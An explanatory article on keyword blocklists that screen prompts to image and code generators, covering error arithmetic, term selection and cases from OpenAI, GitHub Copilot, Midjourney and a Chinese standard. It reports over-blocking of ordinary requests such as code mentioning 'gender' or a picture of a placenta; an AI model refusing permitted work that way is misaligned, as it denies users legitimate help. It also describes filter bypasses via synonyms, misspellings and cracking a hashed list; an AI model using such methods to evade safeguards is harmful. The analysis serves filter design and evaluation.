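# Blocklists and keyword filters on prompts to generative AI

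## What a prompt filter does and where it sits

A generative model is a program that produces images, text, video or sound in response to a written request, called the prompt. Companies that run these models forbid some kinds of output, and one of the oldest and cheapest ways to enforce a ban is to check the words of the prompt before the model processes them. The company writes a blocklist (a "blacklist" in older texts) of forbidden words, phrases or patterns. A keyword filter compares each prompt with that list and acts on a match, usually by refusing the request.

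Keyword filtering is much older than generative AI. Internet forums, chat rooms and online games ran word filters that scanned each post and covered swear words with asterisks or replaced them with milder ones. Their mistakes became a running joke, since a filter that matches only a run of letters finds "butt" in "butter". The lists could also grow very long. In 2017, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab examined more than 180,000 distinct banned keywords from mobile games in China. Image generators adopted the method early. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports improved "text filters" a month after the company first let a small group of outsiders try the image generator.

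On a forum, moderators object to the word itself, so covering it with asterisks removes the offence. In a prompt, the word is only an instruction, and the operator objects to the image it may produce. That image doesn't exist yet when the filter runs, so the filter checks the text as a stand-in for it. Most of the trouble with prompt filters comes from this substitution.

### From prompt to picture

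Suppose an operator bans pictures of dogs and keeps a blocklist with a single entry, "dog". A user types "a puppy asleep on a red sofa".

The text arrives as a string, a sequence of characters. The keyword filter searches the string for "dog", finds no match and lets the prompt through.

In some systems a language model now rewrites the prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes such a step, in which GPT-4 expands a vague request into a detailed one and sends it to the image model. The image model might then receive a description of a golden puppy on a velvet sofa in afternoon light, most of which the user never typed.

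Next, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are numbered units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually has its own token, while a rarer one is split into pieces. "Dogsled" might become "dog" and "sled", and the misspelling "d0g" might become three single characters. After this step, the system works with the token numbers, which reflect the spelling only indirectly, through the choice of tokens.

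A text encoder then turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. In an invented example, the embedding of "dog" is (4, 3, 0), "puppy" is (3, 4, 0) and "teapot" is (0, 0, 5), each with length 5. For "dog" and "puppy", the top is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. For "dog" and "teapot", the top is 0, so the similarity is 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers that the encoder learns in training, though the similarity of unrelated words is rarely exactly zero.

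Cosine similarity compares direction and ignores length, so (8, 6, 0) would score a perfect 1 against "dog". *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) used cosine similarity to compare the eleven harm scores that OpenAI's moderation tool gave prompts before and after DALL·E 3 rewrote them. In one example the similarity was 0.74, although the overall size of the scores had dropped by 98%. The rewritten prompt kept the topic but lost nearly all of its harshness, a change that cosine similarity alone would not have shown.

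Finally, the image model turns the embedding into a picture, here of a sleeping dog on a red sofa. A last check may inspect the picture, and if it recognises the dog, the user gets an error message instead.

Villa and colleagues mark four places along this route where a check can stand:

| Where the check stands | What it has to work with | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| On the prompt as typed | The user's exact characters | Anything that rewriting or generation adds later |
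| On the rewritten prompt | The words that the image model will receive | The user's own wording, unless the system passes it along |
| On the embedding | An approximation of the meaning | The exact spelling, and whatever the encoder represents badly |
| On the finished image | The picture itself | The request behind it, unless the check also receives the prompt |

Cost is a good reason to put a keyword filter first. Comparing strings takes almost no computing, whereas a successful request to DALL·E 3 could take 15 seconds or more in tests by Villa and colleagues. A check on the output can start only after the operator has paid to generate the picture. Video generators use a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes checks on prompts and on the frames and audio transcripts of the finished video.

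### Other checks in the same places

A keyword filter can run alongside checks that work differently. A classifier is a trained model that estimates whether a text or image breaks a rule. It can flag "puppy" even if that word is on no list, but the operator can't correct its mistakes by deleting a single entry. A refusal comes from the generative system itself, when the chat model that should pass on or rewrite the request declines because of its training or instructions. A check on the output is usually also a classifier, applied to the generated image.

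Model refusals are less predictable than keyword blocklists. Villa and colleagues sometimes saw DALL·E 3 reject a prompt and accept the identical text on another attempt, which they attributed to randomness in the language model that rewrites prompts. A plain keyword filter always gives the same result for the same text, which makes it easy to test but also makes it easy for outsiders to learn what it blocks.

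A system can filter prompts by rewriting them instead of refusing them. DALL·E 3 accepted 33 of the English test prompts that Villa and colleagues had collected from earlier attacks, and for the median prompt, rewriting cut the size of the harm scores by 84%. Some of this filtering is deliberate, as in OpenAI's example of a prompt where the system replaced the name of a head of state with "a political leader" before generating the image.

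OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 compares checking the prompt with checking the image. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts written to provoke violations, and an automated grader judged that 685 broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 529 of these (77.2%), the image check 598 (87.3%), and the two together 658 (96.1%). In the product's slower "thinking" mode, which turns many bad requests into harmless ones before drawing, the prompt check caught only 222 of the 464 violating images that remained (47.8%). Both checks are trained models, so these figures don't measure how well a blocklist works. A plain list would presumably do worse on prompts of this kind, but OpenAI gives no such comparison.

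### Strings, meanings and the errors between them

A keyword filter that lists "dog" matches "a dog asleep on a red sofa" but not "a puppy asleep on a red sofa". The two prompts have similar embeddings in the image model and would produce pictures that are hard to tell apart. The filter also matches "a hot dog with mustard", which has nothing to do with dogs. Because the filter compares only characters, its verdict can conflict with the prompt's meaning, which determines the model's output.

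The operator should add "puppy" to the list, but "a young spaniel" will still get through. Some requests contain no word that anyone would think of listing. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a real celebrity in response to "a famous pop-star", which contains no name for a list to match. The company uses the term "visual synonyms" for innocent words that produce a picture it wants to moderate, such as "red liquid" in place of "blood". It treats them as a weakness of input classifiers, so the problem isn't limited to lists and applies to any check that must predict the picture from the prompt alone.

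OpenAI also encountered the opposite error while building a classifier for sexual images. It first labelled its training images by running their prompts through a text moderation tool, assuming that a bad prompt produces a bad image. The labels were unreliable, partly because flagged prompts could still produce harmless images, and OpenAI had to clean the data by inspecting the images directly.

Filters that use embeddings can also make mistakes, because an embedding only approximates meaning. Villa and colleagues found that the language model in DALL·E 3 and the encoder behind the image model could interpret a sentence containing a negation differently. For example, an encoder may place "a park without a dog" fairly close to "a park with a dog", although a person would read them as opposites.

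The rule in the example is "no pictures of dogs", and the one-entry list is an attempt to enforce it. An error is a case where the list gives a different result from the rule. A wrongful block, or false positive, is a permitted prompt that the filter stops, such as the one about the hot dog. A miss, or false negative, is a forbidden request that the filter lets through, such as the one from the user who typed "puppy" without ever having heard of the ban.

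A bypass is a miss that someone causes on purpose and that still produces the forbidden content. For example, a user who knows that "dog" is on the list bypasses the filter by typing "puppy" and getting a picture of a dog. If the user types "a loyal four-legged friend" and gets a horse, the prompt has passed the filter, but this is not a bypass because the picture doesn't show a dog.

This is more than a point of vocabulary, because a count that drops the second condition can be wildly off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the whole safety system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the larger share of them, 77.0%, the model named GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst produced a safe picture. The system blocked another 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in a forbidden picture that the safeguards did not stop. A tester who scored every returned image as a success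 for the attacker would report about 78% where the right figure is about 1%. (An automated grader assigned the labels, and OpenAI concedes that some may be wrong, but hardly enough of them to close a gap of that size.)

Stricter checks usually let through fewer unsafe requests but wrongly block more harmless ones. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-4o's built-in image generator, adding the chat model's own refusals to the other safeguards raised the score for avoiding unsafe output from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 0.941 to 0.856. Unsafe results fell by about a third, while needless refusals more than doubled. Whether the stricter check is worthwhile depends on how harmful the prevented images are and how many ordinary users are wrongly refused. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement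 of its newest image model, puts usage at 4 billion images a week. At one prompt per image, a filter that wrongly blocked one prompt in a thousand would turn away about 4 million requests a week.

### What OpenAI discloses about its lists

The clearest statement that a large developer relies on blocklists is a bullet point in the DALL·E 3 system card: "We maintain textual blocklists across a variety of categories". OpenAI says the lists draw on its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and results from early users. The card names two of the categories elsewhere. One list contains the names of living artists, to prevent imitations of their style, and OpenAI promises to update it as needed. The other contains public figures.

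OpenAI extended its blocklist of public figures after counting about 3,500 images of them in a trial with more than 100,000 requests. In the same round, it added refusals by ChatGPT, changed the rewriting step and added a check on the output. On 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures, the share of images showing one fell from 2.5% to zero. On 500 harder prompts taken from the trial, 0.7% still produced a public figure, while ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image component refused 29.0%. Because OpenAI made these changes together, it is impossible to tell how much the longer blocklist contributed.

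Villa and colleagues, working outside the company, tested DALL·E 2 with 25 terms that it always rejected and with slightly misspelled versions of the same terms. They concluded that a blocklist stopped the correct spellings but missed the misspelled ones, all of which a second check then rejected. By the definitions above, these were misses but not bypasses. The researchers inferred this from the service's behaviour, and they admit that their suggestion that the second check compared embeddings is a guess.

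The paper's abstract contrasts DALL·E 2's blocklist with DALL·E 3's use of a language model to rewrite prompts, but OpenAI's system card lists both methods for DALL·E 3. The two systems gave opposite verdicts on 19 of the 84 test prompts. This could be because DALL·E 3's list has different entries, or because it runs after the rewriting, when the offending word may already be gone. OpenAI also notes that ChatGPT and the developer API sometimes have different safeguards, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

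The DALL·E 3 card does not disclose the entries on the lists, how many there are, the rule for matching them, or how often the lists block permitted prompts. An obvious reason to keep the entries secret is that people could use a published list to learn which words to avoid. Villa and colleagues are sceptical of secrecy as a safeguard and argue that it keeps outside researchers from giving useful feedback. Their objection seems strongest for error rates, because a company could publish the share of permitted prompts that its list blocks without revealing any of the words on it.

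OpenAI's more recent documents describe different checks. In April 2026, OpenAI described text classifiers that run before the Images 2.0 model and a "safety reasoning model" that examines both inputs and outputs. By September, for Images 2.5, OpenAI had language models compare each request with its policy before generation began. Neither card mentions blocklists. OpenAI may have dropped them, or it may still run one before the other checks and no longer think it worth mentioning.

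## Choosing the words, and counting what each one wrongly blocks

Operators rarely explain how they choose the words on a blocklist, and the few lists outsiders have seen look as if someone just wrote down every bad word they could think of. In a simple but more careful procedure, the operator writes the rule, collects candidate terms, tests each one on ordinary prompts, decides whether to block it, records the reason and sets a date to review the entry.

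### From a rule to a list

The rule comes before the word list because it determines what counts as an error. "No pictures of dogs" leaves open whether the ban covers a wolf, a cartoon dog or a balloon dog. Until someone decides, nobody can say whether the filter should block "balloon dog".

Public word lists are the easiest source of candidates. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how the makers of C4, a huge collection of web text for training language models, discarded every page containing a word from the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of harmless requests that language models decline because of a single word, draws on another public list, the CMU bad-words list. People compiled these lists for other purposes, usually to catch rude language, and a rude word is weak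 evidence that a prompt asks for a forbidden picture.

By contrast, lists that researchers write for image generators are too broad. The blocked topics in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) include "baby", "knife", "pills", "recipes", "instructions" and "tutorial", and its sensitive places and events include "funeral", "wake" and "leaders". The paper is about rewriting prompts, so a prompt that matches an entry may not be refused. But an operator who copied these entries into a plain keyword filter would block requests for bread recipes and paintings of a ship's wake.

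Incident logs, which record prompts that led to forbidden output, contain the words that real users type, including substitutes an operator might not think of. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for testing the safety of image generators, lists the top 20 keywords for each kind of risk, and "red liquid" appears there beside "blood", consistent with OpenAI's remarks on visual synonyms. The same tables show why it is risky to choose words by how often they appear in bad prompts. The top keywords include "clown", "ants" and "messy" for disturbing content, "battle" and "impact" for weapons, and "power" and "criticism" for political metaphor. All of these are also common in harmless prompts, which an operator can't learn by counting only bad ones.

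People with relevant knowledge can suggest terms and warn about other meanings. A dog breeder would add "whippet" and "saluki" to the list, and a programmer would point out that "pointer" has another meaning. Operators need native speakers to help with other languages, because translated entries can match ordinary English words. The Italian for "dog" is "cane", and an operator who adds it will block requests for candy canes. The list also needs both British and American spellings.

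The operator next tests each candidate term on ordinary prompts, using either a sample of past prompts or live traffic in a mode that records matches without refusing anything, and somebody reads the matches. The sample must come from the service that will use the list, since "pointer" is rare in requests for pictures and common in requests for code. The sample must also be large. If a term matches none of 10,000 permitted prompts, a standard rule of thumb puts its true match rate below 3 in 10,000 with about 95% confidence, so it could still wrongly block almost 300 of every million permitted prompts.

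The operator can also have a match trigger a slower check, such as a classifier, instead of blocking the prompt outright. The record should include the part of the rule that the entry serves, the trial's numbers and who approved it. Without that record, later staff will hesitate to delete an entry, because they can't tell whether it was added on a whim or in response to a serious incident. The review date matters most for slang, names and anything added in a hurry.

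### Words, phrases, pairs and names

An entry can be a single word, a fixed phrase, a pair of words that must both occur somewhere in the prompt, or a name. Under the dog rule, the breed called the boxer shows the differences:

| Form of entry | Example | A wrongful block | A miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | "boxer" | "a boxer in the ring" | Any prompt that avoids the word |
| Phrase | "boxer puppy" | Hardly any | "a puppy, half boxer" |
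| Word pair | "boxer" with "leash" | "a boxer walking his cat on a leash" | "a boxer asleep in its basket" |
| Name | "Laika" | "my niece Laika on a swing" | "the first animal to orbit the Earth" |

Phrases and pairs wrongly block fewer prompts than single words do, because the second word supplies some context. They also take more work to test, since a hundred words on each side make 10,000 possible pairs, and each pair needs its own trial. That work is wasted if one of the words is also blocked on its own. The table in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* contains both "weapon manufacturing" and "manufacturing". In a keyword filter, the first entry would do nothing, because the second would already block every prompt containing the phrase. The second would also block a request for a picture of a car manufacturing plant.

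People's names often block unrelated requests because many surnames are also ordinary words. A list with "Trump", one of the top keywords for political figures in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, will stop requests for pictures of trump cards. Listing only full names avoids this but can still block harmless requests. In 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?*, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius", even in "Julius Caesar petting a cat". "Caesar" alone worked and returned moody pictures of a Roman leader, so the block stopped users who typed the full name without preventing pictures of him. 404 Media found no explanation. Microsoft may have taken a long list of famous names from somewhere and not checked it against the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to stop people from faking pictures of living politicians, the list shouldn't include ancient Romans.

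### How a good filter can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 break the rule. The keyword filter catches 700 of these. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 prompts. About 6.5% of its 10,690 blocks are therefore correct.

A filter that catches 70% of forbidden requests and lets 99% of permitted ones through sounds respectable, so the result surprises most people. The reason is that permitted prompts outnumber forbidden ones by 999 to 1, and a small share of a huge number is still a large number. Statisticians call the share of blocks that are right the filter's precision:

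precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

Here b is the share of all prompts that break the rule (the base rate), c is the share of rule-breaking prompts that the filter catches, and w is the share of permitted prompts that it wrongly blocks. In the example, precision is 0.0007 / (0.0007 + 0.00999), or 6.5%. To raise precision to 50%, the operator would have to cut w from 1% to about 0.07%.

A laboratory test can hide the problem. If a tester runs the same filter on 500 forbidden and 500 permitted prompts, it catches 350 of the first and wrongly stops 5 of the second, so 98.6% of its blocks are right. Only the mixture of prompts has changed. To interpret a precision figure, a reader needs to know the share of forbidden prompts in both the test and the service.

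The same arithmetic can screen a single term before it goes on the blocklist. The odds that a block is right are the term's frequency in forbidden prompts divided by its frequency in permitted ones, multiplied by the odds that a prompt is forbidden, here 1 to 999. If "leash" occurs in 30% of forbidden dog prompts and 0.01% of permitted prompts, the ratio is 3,000, the odds are about 3 to 1, and roughly three quarters of the blocks will be right. If "sofa" occurs in 10% of forbidden prompts and 2% of permitted ones, the ratio is 5, and about 1 block in 200 will be right. With this base rate, a term has to be about a thousand times as common in forbidden prompts as in permitted ones for half its blocks to be right, and "clown" and "ants" would surely fail that test.

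### When to drop a term

Once the filter is running, its log records which listed terms each blocked prompt contained. A reviewer reads the blocked prompts, or a random sample for the terms that block the most, and marks each block right or wrong against the written rule. The reviewer can't always be sure from the prompt alone, because OpenAI found that a bad-looking prompt can produce a harmless picture. To be more certain, the operator can run some of the blocked prompts privately and look at the results.

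In another invented example, an operator with the dog rule has these figures for a month:

| Term | Blocks | Right | Share right | Right, with no other term matching | Wrong, with no other term matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 400 | 320 | 80% | 237 | 65 |
| "spaniel" | 50 | 49 | 98% | 30 | 1 |
| "husky" | 300 | 90 | 30% | 60 | 205 |
| "boxer" | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 6 | 1,950 |

The last two columns matter for the decision, because deleting a term changes the outcome only for prompts that no other entry would stop. "Boxer" was in 40 forbidden prompts, but 34 of those also contained "dog". If the operator deletes "boxer", 6 forbidden requests a month get past the list and 1,950 people get their pictures of prizefighters. (The other 10 wrongful blocks will continue, since a boxer eating a hot dog matches twice.)

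Whether stopping 6 forbidden requests justifies 1,950 wrongful blocks depends on the harm. Let k be the number of wrongful blocks that the operator would accept to stop one forbidden request. A term is worth keeping if at least 1 / (k + 1) of the blocks that it alone causes are right. With k at 20, the threshold is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. "Husky" meets it, with 60 right blocks out of 265 (23%), but "boxer" doesn't, with 6 out of 1,956 (0.3%). For the gravest harms, k might run into the thousands, and then "boxer" would stay too. Setting k is a matter of judgement, but an operator who never writes it down still chooses a value, without knowing what it is, when deciding whether to keep each term.

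These figures somewhat overstate the list's benefit. If a check on the finished image would catch nine of every ten dogs anyway, the 6 requests that only "boxer" stops would otherwise lead to less than one extra dog picture a month. Estimates based on small counts are also imprecise. If a reviewer samples 200 of the 2,000 "boxer" blocks and finds 4 right, the true share of correct blocks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

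### Copilot's 1,170 hashed terms

GitHub's Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. NYU's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, found that Copilot came with a coded list of 1,170 terms, which it used to block offensive input and suggestions. Besides offensive terms, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

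GitHub had hashed the list. A hash function turns text of any length into a fixed-size number that is meant to be hard to turn back into the text. The filter can hash each word the programmer types and compare the result with the stored numbers, so the software doesn't have to contain the listed words in readable form.

Hashing protects a secret only if the secret is hard to guess. An attacker can hash every word in a dictionary and see which results appear on the list, without reversing the function, as thieves do with stolen passwords. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, did this by adapting John the Ripper, a password-guessing program. His code shows that each hash was a 32-bit number, so there were only about 4.3 billion possible values. It also shows that GitHub had added no salt, which is extra text mixed in before hashing so that an attacker can't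 reuse earlier work. A salt wouldn't have helped much, because it would have come with the software too.

Short hashes left some doubt about individual entries, because different texts can share a hash. For dictionary words the doubt is tiny. If someone hashes 500,000 words and compares them with 1,170 entries, the expected number of accidental matches is 500,000 × 1,170 / 4.3 billion, or about 0.14. For slang and invented words, the guesser has to try arbitrary strings of letters. Dolan-Gavitt, posting as moyix, wrote a program that tries every string of 11 lowercase letters, and a commenter replied with a faster method that took about a minute on an ordinary processor. There are about 3.7 quadrillion such strings, so roughly 855,000 share each hash value. Nearly all are gibberish, and a person has to pick out the one that looks like a word.

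A hash that takes a tenth of a second to compute would have lengthened the dictionary search to about 14 hours on one processor, but it would also have made the filter slow. An operator that must keep its list secret has to keep it on its own servers.

Dolan-Gavitt told NYU that the approach was "not a very sophisticated" one and that some entries seemed more likely to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users. That would explain why the list included countries and political labels, since a suggestion that finished a comment about Israel or Palestine could easily have gone viral. But programmers constantly type country names in menus, address forms and tables of dialling codes, so only a very small share of the blocks on "Israel" must have been correct. Blocking the term is a very poor way to enforce a rule against offensive code, though it may be justified under an unwritten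 rule against bad publicity.

Users later ran into the same kind of problem with "gender" and "sex". In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's site, the person who opened the thread labelled the behaviour a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". Another user, who worked in fashion, wrote that age and gender were integral to fashion data and had nothing to do with politics. In the forum thread *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*, one person doubted that the problem still existed. Another replied that autocomplete had failed when they tried it on a script involving gender, and suggested that the chat version didn't have the same fault. Somebody in the same thread who had been writing a program to detect slurs reported that Copilot would not run until the list of slurs was removed from the file.

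These are anecdotes from annoyed users, who inferred the cause from the tool's behaviour. Still, an operator who had tested a block on "gender" against a sample of ordinary code would have found the problem within minutes.

### Midjourney's ban on anatomy

In 2023, the image generator Midjourney filtered prompts using an unpublished list of keywords. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reports that it refused a prompt from Julia Rockwell, a data analyst in North Carolina who wanted a cheerful picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. In tests for the article, Midjourney blocked "abortion", "condom", "IUD" and "speculum" but drew an antique stethoscope. It also blocked "cervix", "uterine" and "fallopian tubes" but allowed "liver" and "kidney".

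Midjourney said it kept its images to the equivalent of a PG-13 film, and its rules prohibited nudity and sexual organs, which don't include the placenta. The pattern of blocked words suggests that somebody listed everything to do with reproduction as a stand-in for pornography.

The ban did address a real problem, though, because the model produced rule-breaking pictures from innocent requests. One of Rockwell's medical prompts got through because the list contained the American spelling of a word but not the British one, and the pictures showed nudity and injuries unrelated to medical treatment. The article's author then described an abortion without using the banned word and got a grotesque picture with sexual overtones. Bill Howe, who studies AI at the University of Washington, speculated that the sexual element reflected the amount of pornography in Midjourney's model. Such cases are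 hard to mark as right or wrong blocks, because the picture would justify the block even though the user asked for nothing forbidden. The operator should log them separately, since deleting the word from the list won't help the user until the model is fixed. Howe told The Intercept that filtering the training data is slow and expensive, so companies "lock down the prompts", which leads to many errors in both directions.

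David Holz, who runs Midjourney, said at the time that he was testing a replacement that "won't rely on 'banned words'". Starting in May 2023, Midjourney moved to a system that evaluates the whole prompt, so whether a word is acceptable can depend on its context.

### Keyword libraries in China's national standard

While Midjourney moved away from word lists, China wrote them into a national standard. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services for the public. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with state bodies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it into English.

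The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 keywords and cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by gender, age, belief, occupation or health, and each needs at least 100. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides how to divide the remaining 7,500 among them. The provider must update the library at least once a week.

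It is easy to read this as an order to run every user's prompt past 10,000 forbidden words. The text is looser than that. Keywords appear in four places, and the size applies to only one of them:

| Where keywords come in | What the standard says | Size of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers filter all of it before training, by methods such as keywords, classification models and manual checks | None given |
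| Users' input | Providers detect illegal or "unhealthy" input with keywords, classification models and other means, and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter it | None given |
| Output of models on a user's device | A security module reviews it with keyword libraries or similar technology and gets regular updates when online | None given |
| Preparing a safety assessment | The provider builds a keyword library | At least 10,000, updated weekly |

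The last row comes from an appendix of reference methods. The assessment uses keywords or classifiers to spot-check at least a tenth of the training data, and 98% of that sample must pass. It checks the model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions the same way, and 90% of those must pass. For users' input, the assessor only checks whether the provider has a detection mechanism and has announced its rule on suspensions. A provider that has built a library of 10,000 terms will probably use it on prompts as well, but the standard doesn't require that.

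Choosing 17 of the standard's 31 risks is sensible in one respect, because the others include defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement, which have no distinctive vocabulary. The standard relies on classification models for those.

Its weakness is that the requirements only push the list to grow. They set a minimum size and require weekly updates, but they don't require anyone to measure what a term wrongly blocks or to remove the term. Small errors add up in a list this long. If each of 10,000 terms wrongly blocks one permitted prompt in a million, and two terms rarely block the same prompt, together they block 1% of permitted prompts. That is the same rate as in the base-rate example, where about 6.5% of blocks were correct.

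The standard also covers over-blocking, in another part of the document. Models must answer all questions that aren't obviously extreme or obvious attempts to draw out illegal content. To test this, providers build a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, covering subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity, history, gender, age and health. The assessor puts at least 300 of them to the model, which may refuse no more than 5%. The bank is a good test because its subjects overlap heavily with those of the keyword library, and a word that occurs in discriminatory text also occurs in ordinary questions about the same group. But the test measures the model's refusals, and the standard doesn't specify whether the assessor leaves the keyword filter switched on. An operator anywhere could run a similar bank through the whole service, including the filter.

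### Who gets the wrongful blocks

A low overall rate of wrongly blocked prompts can hide a much higher rate for prompts about a small group. If 2% of prompts concern the group, and the filter wrongly blocks a fifth of those and about 0.6% of the rest, the overall rate is still only about 1%.

The best measurement of this effect for a plain word list comes from training data. Dodge and colleagues compared the C4 dataset with a version that had not been filtered by its word list. The list cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million. Although the list mainly targeted obscenity, only 31% of the removed documents in a sample were largely sexual. The filter disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities, and documents that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The listed words appear in pornography and abuse,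 but also in what people write about their own lives.

The list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of those that remained. A longer text is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its subject. Most prompts are short, which lowers the risk, but a pasted chapter or code file is as likely to be blocked as a web page. The other results apply only partly to prompts, because web pages and requests contain different language. No comparable measurement seems to exist for the blocklist of a working generative service.

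More elaborate tools have the same problem. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested one traditional moderation service and four aimed at generative AI, and found that they wrongly flagged identity-related text more often than other text. The errors followed stereotypes, as the services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. Language models can react to single words too. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, slurs and sexual terms top the tables of words that trigger refusals. Replacing the word that most strongly triggered refusals also made models refuse harmful prompts less often, so their refusals depend partly on vocabulary.

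Slurs are the hardest entries to judge. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* discusses reclaimed terms, which began as insults but are now used by members of the targeted group for themselves. A single-word entry blocks both uses, and most of the wrongly blocked prompts may well come from the group it is meant to protect.

An operator can look for unequal treatment by changing only the name of the group in otherwise identical prompts. Fasching and Lelkes used a similar method to test seven moderation systems, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. Each test sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of a group and a hateful phrase. The systems gave fairly similar results for groups defined by race, gender and sexual orientation, but much less similar results for groups defined by education, interests or class. A test for wrongful blocks should use harmless phrases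 instead, such as "a wedding portrait of a ___ couple" with forty different words in the gap. If the filter blocks three of the forty prompts, the operator can examine the three blocklist entries responsible.

### Secret lists and published ones

Publishing a blocklist could show people which words to avoid. A list of slurs is also unpleasant to publish, and one that includes "Israel" and "Palestine" is likely to cause controversy. Keeping the list secret may prevent some casual misuse, because someone who gets a refusal and doesn't know why may give up.

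Users can often work out what is on a secret blocklist. Midjourney's refusals named the blocked word, as in "The word 'abortion' is banned", so every block revealed an entry. Tokenized's *Are you looking for a list of banned words in Midjourney?* points readers to a copy that users maintained. When a service doesn't name the word, a patient user can find it by submitting parts of the prompt separately. Outside researchers can also measure hidden moderation. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) collected evidence that chatbots' web interfaces consistently apply more restrictive moderation. Secrecy therefore mostly delays a determined person, while an honest user blocked for writing "gender" has no documentation to consult.

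Publishing a blocklist helps outsiders measure what it removes. Dodge and colleagues could do this for C4's word list because the list was public and they had the text from before the filter ran. Nobody outside Midjourney could do the same for "placenta". Howe complained to The Intercept that secrecy over models and training data leaves outsiders little science to do, and his complaint applies equally to lists. Marshini Chetty, a computer scientist whom UChicago CS quotes, argues that more transparent moderation policies would let users satisfy their curiosity while limiting harm.

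*Which Words a Model Fears* carries the same risk, because its word tables could help someone lower a model's refusals on harmful prompts. The researchers knew this but released the tables for research use, reasoning that developers need to know about the weakness to fix it. They also reported that the responses became only slightly more harmful.

The case for publishing most of a list seems stronger, with exceptions for entries that would do harm if published, such as code words that abusers use to find one another. An operator unwilling to publish that much can still publish the written rule, the number of entries under each part, and the share of blocks that reviewers found correct. It can also tell a blocked user which part of the rule the prompt triggered and offer a button to dispute the block. Each dispute adds a labelled example to the log, and the terms with the most upheld disputes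 are the first to review.

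## Matching a prompt against the list

Prompts vary in alphabet, capitalisation and spelling, and the filter has to find the listed terms regardless. A typical filter decodes the text, normalises it, splits it into words, searches for matches, applies exceptions, acts on the matches that remain and logs the result. A mistake at an early step affects all the later steps.

### Decoding and normalising

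A prompt reaches the server as bytes, which software decodes into characters. The filter has to decode the text the same way as the rest of the system. For example, a web form may send the space in "guide dog" as "%20". If the filter checks the text before another program turns "%20" back into a space, an entry for "guide dog" won't match.

Normalisation then rewrites the text into one standard form, so that a single entry covers many ways of writing a word. The operator has to normalise the list too, or an entry with a capital letter could never match a prompt in lowercase. The filter should work on a copy of the user's text. The main risk is then that two different words become identical in the copy, which can cause a wrongful block. The filter also needs a record of where each character in the copy came from, because some changes alter the length of the text and a later step may have to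 delete the exact word from the original.

Unicode, the standard that gives a number to each character in the world's writing systems, often has several characters for what a reader would consider the same letter. For example, Japanese text may contain full-width Latin letters, such as "ｄｏｇ", which are as wide as Japanese characters. Compatibility normalisation, or NFKC, replaces these and other variants, such as bold mathematical letters, with ordinary letters. It also combines a letter and a separate accent into one accented character. NFKC can change the meaning of text, as when "2⁵" becomes "25", but it loses little that matters to a word filter.

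NFKC leaves accents in place. Some operators also strip them so that "cafe" matches "café", but this causes more false matches. The Turkish word "doğ" ("be born") becomes "dog", so a filter that blocks "dog" even inside longer words would refuse "doğum günü pastası" ("birthday cake").

Case folding removes the difference between capital and small letters, so "Dog" and "DOG" both become "dog". English loses only a few distinctions, such as the one between "Polish" and "polish". In German, full case folding also turns "ß" into "ss", which makes "Maße" (dimensions) identical to "Masse" (mass). Turkish has separate letters for i with and without a dot, but the default rule turns every capital I into a dotted i, so "KIR" (countryside) becomes "kir" (dirt).

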